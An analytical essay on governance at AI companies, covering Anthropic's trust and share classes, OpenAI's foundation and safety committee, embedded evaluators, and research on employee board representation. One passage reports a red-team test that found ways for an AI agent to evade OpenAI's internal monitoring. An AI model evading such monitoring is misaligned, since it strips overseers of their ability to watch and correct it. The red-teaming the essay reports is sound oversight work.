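Commitments are easiest to check when shares have already changed hands. Commitments that depend on a distant event are easier to make and to remove. OpenAI, for example, removed its cap on investor returns long before it would have cost most investors anything.

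### What staff can ask for

Employees who want better evidence about jobs should first consider who gets the data. A company could give usage figures for business customers, by industry and month, to a government statistical agency or a university with a secure data centre. Economists there could match the figures with payroll records without either side seeing the other's raw files. The company could leave out any industry with so few customers that a reader might identify one. Someone outside the company should choose the projects, because otherwise the company could avoid unwelcome findings by rejecting the research questions, without having to suppress any results.

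Staff can also ask for a rule that makes it harder for the company to hide unwelcome results. Medical researchers publicly register clinical trials before starting them, which makes it much harder for a drug company to hide the ones that fail. An AI company could register its economic studies the same way, including those by its own staff, and list each study's question and expected completion date. The company could have 30 days to check a draft for private data and factual errors, after which the economist would be free to publish. If the company disagreed with the conclusions, it could publish a reply. An engineer with no training in economics could see from the list that a study due in March hadn't appeared by September.

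When a company changes how it measures usage, it should use both the old and new methods for at least one report. This takes little extra work, and without it, an apparent fall in automation could be due to a change in how usage is labeled.

Advance notice of changes is the most valuable thing to ask for in a promise to share money. OpenAI set out plans to restructure in December 2024, ten months before it removed its profit cap, and critics, including former employees, used that time to take their objections to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Critics have no such chance when a company can amend a pledge overnight, so the 60 days' notice suggested for safety commitments should also cover pledges to share money.

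Anthropic staff could make an even smaller request. They could ask the board to change "may" to "will" in the rule for adding shares to the fund, and to publish the prices at which the rule applies. Anyone could then tell from the share price what the company owed. The request would be clear, but the board would have a real reason to refuse it, because the first addition would be worth more than $40 billion at the price that triggered it.

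## Governance structures that give commitments force

If Anthropic's board changed "may" to "will", a later board could change it back. Employees who rely on a commitment therefore need to know who can drop it and whether anyone else can stop them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people with these powers are mainly founders, trustees, directors and a foundation's board. Anthropic has also given its employees a small formal role.

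### Anthropic's founders and trust

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, explains that the general shareholder vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they control three seats. The trust elects its directors with a single Class T share, which has no general vote and no claim on the company's value. Even an investor who bought every ordinary share couldn't elect a director without the founders' agreement.

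Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't one of the seven. According to Lichtenberg, if the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Employees' ordinary shares would then carry more weight than their portion of the company's stock suggests, because Amazon and Google own non-voting stock.

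The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The trust's majority on the board currently depends on one seat. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat, but Zinner notes that one of its four appointments needs an additional approval, so a refusal could leave the board evenly split again.

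Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. But as Popular AI pointed out, the trust doesn't run the company, so its main way to stop a decision is through the directors it chooses. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice helps only if the trustees can persuade or replace directors before the company acts.

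### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

Anthropic's stock for employees, called Class E, has limited votes, and the company's co-founders don't receive it. Anthropic planned to authorise the class when its share offering was complete, and it announced that the offering had closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Popular AI describes the employee votes as covering "specified protections". A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described a planned class of employee stock that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The article is a Reuters story relaying a report by The Information.

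In Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both descriptions fit this reading if the employee vote matters mainly when the founders and the trust disagree. The founders would then need the employees' support to override the trustees, and employees could protect the trust by withholding it. In that case, Class E would be a real check on the founders, but it would give employees no say over whether to release a model.

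The strength of that check depends on the threshold. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had one vote, a majority would be 2,651 people and two-thirds would be 3,534. If only votes cast counted and half the staff didn't vote, a majority would be 1,326. An employee who wants to use this vote would need to check the charter for the threshold, the matters the vote covers and how people who don't vote are counted. It also matters whether managers can see how each person voted.

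Employees might not reliably protect Anthropic's trust. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all of them sided with the chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a profitable model, the founders could tell employees that the trust was destroying the value of their shares.

A confidential ballot would help, and so would a rule giving the trustees time to explain their case to staff before the vote. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to choose sides without hearing the board's case.

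### Whether the trust is too weak or too strong

People who think the trust is weak worry most that shareholders can override it. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and these provisions a safeguard in case it failed.

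In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets its basic rules. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was private, as was a voting agreement that might also have limited whom the trust could appoint. loops urged Anthropic to publish both. Employees can't judge how well the trust protects a commitment without knowing how many votes it would take to remove the trust.

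The law professor Jesse Fried has nearly the opposite worry. He complained to Fortune (2026) about the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, saying its members could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". The board's supporters wanted it to protect the brand's social mission, but a dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory led several American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever.

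Anthropic's trustees are open to the same complaint. They choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, although they must give a board committee advance notice of appointments. A shareholder override is one remedy for bad trustees, but shareholders could also use it against good trustees who blocked something profitable. A better rule would let shareholders or a court remove a trustee for misconduct, but not for a safety decision they disliked.

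Another objection concerns the trustees' backgrounds. Anthropic told investors that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is known mainly for that work, left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

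That is a reasonable criticism, though trustees can hire technical advisers and ask for outside reviews. Bernanke has also spent his career studying the whole economy, which gives him expertise most engineers lack. A trust that includes him should be better able than the safety team to question a forecast of job losses.

The trust's defenders can point out that its members, unlike founders, investors and most employees, don't lose money when Anthropic delays a model. But John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, has written that the trustees must help the company combine profit with its mission, so their purpose isn't to put safety first in every dispute.

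The trust hasn't visibly stopped Anthropic from weakening a commitment. In February 2026, it gained the right to elect four directors, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Perhaps the trustees agreed with the rewrite, as some outside experts did, or privately won changes to it. Minutes showing that they asked for changes and got them would be good evidence that the trust works.

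The founders' control can also protect safety decisions. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei delayed the company's next model, and ordinary shareholders could not outvote him. The same control would have protected a decision to train the model early.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can remove them. It therefore has more direct control than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors.

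The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation because they oversee charities' assets. In October of that year, they agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
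- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's board, whose meetings the chair can attend as an observer.
- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including that chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. Suppose a two-week delay would cost $67 million and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Anthropic's directors may weigh the money against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a loss to shareholders, though they could argue that the mission needs the revenue. That argument is hard to disprove, and it could let shareholders' interests influence the decision anyway.

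The committee's power to halt a release is the clearest veto at either company. It also makes OpenAI's safety framework less of a weak point, because the committee could still stop a dangerous model if managers raised a risk threshold so that it passed. But the committee doesn't appear to have used this power publicly, so outsiders don't know how much evidence it would need or how it would respond to pressure from the chief executive.

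Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would act independently. When the reorganisation took effect, all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chaired the committee. The same people would therefore approve a strategy as company directors and then oversee it as foundation directors. Directors who sit only on the foundation's board can question a strategy, but there are too few of them to outvote the others.

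The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. If it still owns 26 percent of OpenAI, its stake was worth about $220 billion at the August 2026 valuation. A delay that lowered that valuation by 2 percent would cost it about $4.4 billion. Because the foundation could spend that money on charity, its directors can sincerely want OpenAI to be worth more, which makes the conflict harder to notice than a director's wish to get rich.

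The main reason to think these conditions have some force is that the attorneys general can investigate and go to court, and OpenAI can't dismiss them. But they have small staffs for such a technical subject and depend on OpenAI for much of their information. An employee who knows that managers withheld a test result from the committee could help them a great deal, but should get legal advice first, because whistleblower laws may not cover a report of a broken condition.

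OpenAI's employees have no vote under these conditions. They can try to reach the committee, as the three dismissed researchers did with their open letter in October, but only the committee can decide to act.

### Who can block four decisions

The table shows who inside the company has the formal power to block each decision. Governments and courts may also be able to block some of them.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Employees |
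|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | The chief executive or a majority of directors | The chief executive, a majority of directors, or the foundation's safety committee | No formal veto at either company |
| Weaken a safety framework | A majority of directors | OpenAI's leaders or a majority of directors; the committee can still halt a release that the new version allows | No known veto at either company |
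| Replace the chief executive | A majority of directors, so the trust's four can decide if all are in office and agree | A majority of directors, whom the foundation can replace | No vote; staff can threaten to leave |
| Sell the company in a merger | A majority of directors, or the founders through the general vote | A majority of directors, whom the foundation can replace, or shareholders with enough votes | Too few ordinary votes; Class E matters only if the charter covers a sale |

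The trust's greatest power is to replace Anthropic's chief executive. Its four directors could dismiss Amodei even if he and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, objected. They would then have to run a company where he and the other founders still held most of the general vote and thousands of employees might prefer him to the trustees, as OpenAI's staff preferred Altman to their board.

Blocking a sale is much easier than removing someone powerful, because the people who object only have to keep things as they are. Either the founders or the trust's directors could refuse a merger and carry on running Anthropic. A governance body is therefore more reliable when a company needs its consent for a change than when it has to remove someone. Companies could apply this to safety frameworks by requiring the trust's or committee's consent before weakening a rule.

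### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors who rely on executives for information may not learn that the company is at risk of breaking a commitment. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, can give directors a second source of information.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given this kind of access to six people from METR. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

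OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An evaluator can refuse the delay, but it has a reason to agree if it hopes for renewed access.

The comparison with bank examiners makes both companies sound more accountable than they are. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings. METR has no such authority, and its access depends on the companies' consent. If METR found that Anthropic had skipped a required test, it could tell the public, the directors or the trustees, but it couldn't stop the release.

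Redaction can also remove a lot, as it did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research. A company can justify each redaction separately and still leave a report that nobody outside can evaluate. A useful rule would let the evaluator publish how much the company removed and whether the remaining evidence supports the same conclusion. It would also cap any delay, perhaps at 30 days, and require the company to give the full version to the trust or safety committee.

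Close access has already produced findings that a written questionnaire probably would have missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have planned some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that the test helped.

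Evaluators can also make an employee's warning more credible. An engineer who says that a training run has no monitoring may seem to hold a grudge against the team that runs it. An evaluator with access to the same logs can check the claim within a day, and doesn't depend on the engineer's manager for a promotion. But engineers will talk freely only if the company has said in writing what they may share.

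### Employees on company boards

None of these arrangements lets employees choose a director. Many European countries require some companies to let them, a system called codetermination. In Germany, whose version is the best studied, a large company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at most companies with more than 500 workers, and half at those with more than 2,000. At these larger companies, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie.

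The effects of employee directors are hard to measure by comparing companies with and without them, because the companies also differ in size and age. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Before August 1994, the law required even small stock corporations to give employees a third of the board seats, with an exception for family firms. A reform then exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 workers, but most existing ones had to keep their employee directors.

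Two otherwise similar companies could therefore have different boards for decades because one had incorporated a few months earlier. Jäger and colleagues compared companies founded before and after the cutoff date. To check whether something else had changed in 1994, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules the reform had not changed.

Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages or on the share of company income that went to workers. They also didn't reduce investment, and companies with employee directors had, if anything, more capital. Economists had worried that investors would hold back if workers could demand a larger share of the returns from new equipment.

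The result makes it hard for opponents of codetermination to claim that a minority of employee directors ruins a company, but supporters still have to explain why workers got so little from a third of the seats. The simplest explanation is that shareholders still held two-thirds of the votes.

Studies in the Nordic countries found something similar. Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that employee directors had little or no effect on Norwegian workers' earnings after accounting for company size and unionisation. Workers earned more at companies with employee directors, but those companies also tended to be larger and more unionised.

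*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studies a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Companies could put the representatives on a board or an advisory body. The paper compares companies above and below the threshold, before and after the law. Productivity and company survival rose slightly. Workers were no less likely to resign, although Hirschman's account would predict fewer resignations because people with more voice have less reason to leave.

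Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that codetermination has zero or slightly positive effects on workers and companies. They suggested that the laws give workers little real authority, that the countries with such laws already had a lot of informal cooperation, and that unions and national wage agreements may serve much of the same purpose.

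Some earlier research was less favourable. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that German companies where employees held half the board seats had stock market values 31 percent lower than those where employees held a third. But only large companies must give employees half the seats, so the comparison may partly reflect size. The 1994 reform allows a cleaner test, though it provides less evidence about boards where employees hold half the seats.

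Giving employees half the seats on the board may not prevent a company from hurting outsiders. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Employees' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board. The software had been in use for years and some engineers knew about it, but the representatives may never have learned of it, and directors can't act on warnings that don't reach them.

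### Works councils

German employees can also elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees, to represent them in dealings with managers there. The company must consult the council before dismissing someone and needs its agreement on certain matters, such as working hours and technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess the use of AI has had the right to bring in an outside expert, normally at the employer's expense.

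Who sits on a council appears to affect what it achieves for workers. In *Worker Representatives*, Julian Budde, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2024) used events such as retirements to study what happened when council members were replaced by people from different backgrounds. Workplaces with more blue-collar representatives on their councils had fewer involuntary job losses. Blue-collar workers cared more about job security, so the result suggests that representatives pursue what matters to people like themselves. An AI company's council might therefore work hard on promotions and visas but pay little attention to testing models for biological weapons risks, unless its members cared about that testing.

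A works council at an AI company's German office could probably object to software that records engineers' keystrokes, but it couldn't veto a model release in California. British law gives DeepMind's London staff weaker rights. There, 2 percent of a company's employees, and at least 15 people, can ask the company to negotiate an arrangement for informing and consulting staff. The standard rules for these arrangements cover the company's prospects, jobs and major changes to how people work, but they don't let staff choose the company's customers.

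### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The German reform mostly affected small companies, and Jäger and colleagues measured wages and investment, not safety. AI companies employ thousands of people with scarce skills and valuable stock, and a bad decision could harm people who have never heard of the company. We can't tell from these studies whether an employee director would have stopped a dangerous release.

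The evidence weakens the claim that putting an employee on the board would scare off investors. It also suggests that one employee director on a board of seven would rarely change a vote, so the better reason to have one is the information they could bring. An employee director at Anthropic could tell the board, before it approved a release, that a test had taken two days when the team needed ten. But that director would owe duties to the company and couldn't simply publish what the board had discussed.

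Isabelle Ferreras, a Belgian sociologist, wants to give workers much more than a minority of board seats. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she argues that a company governs the people who work for it, so they should help choose its government. Her proposal, economic bicameralism, would give a company two chambers, as many parliaments have. Investors would elect one and workers the other. The company's leaders would answer to both, and a major decision would need a majority in each.

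A governance structure with separate chambers for workers and investors would give an AI company's employees a veto. Managers couldn't weaken the safety framework or sign a military contract that needed the chambers' approval unless the workers' chamber agreed. Workers couldn't impose a six-month pause alone, because the investors' chamber could refuse. If the chambers disagreed about a release, the outcome would depend on the default. The release would be delayed if it needed approval from both chambers, but it would go ahead if both had to agree to stop it.

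The two chambers might also agree too often at a company where employees own billions of dollars of stock. The workers' chamber would be more independent if it included people without stock. Ferreras's reasoning supports including data labellers, since an AI company in San Francisco can control the working day of a labeller in Nairobi almost as closely as that of its own staff. But an insurance clerk who loses a job to the company's model would get no vote under the same reasoning, because the company never governed the clerk's work. Protecting such clerks would still require a law, or a commitment that someone outside the company can enforce.

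An American company could add employee directors without a new law. Delaware allows a company to give a class of stock the right to elect particular directors, which is how Anthropic's trust elects its four. Anthropic could amend its charter to let holders of Class E stock elect one. It would need to be more careful about setting up its own works council, because American labour law forbids employers to dominate or support an organisation that deals with them over pay and working conditions. Electing a director by secret ballot would avoid much of that problem, and the founders would keep their majority of the general vote.
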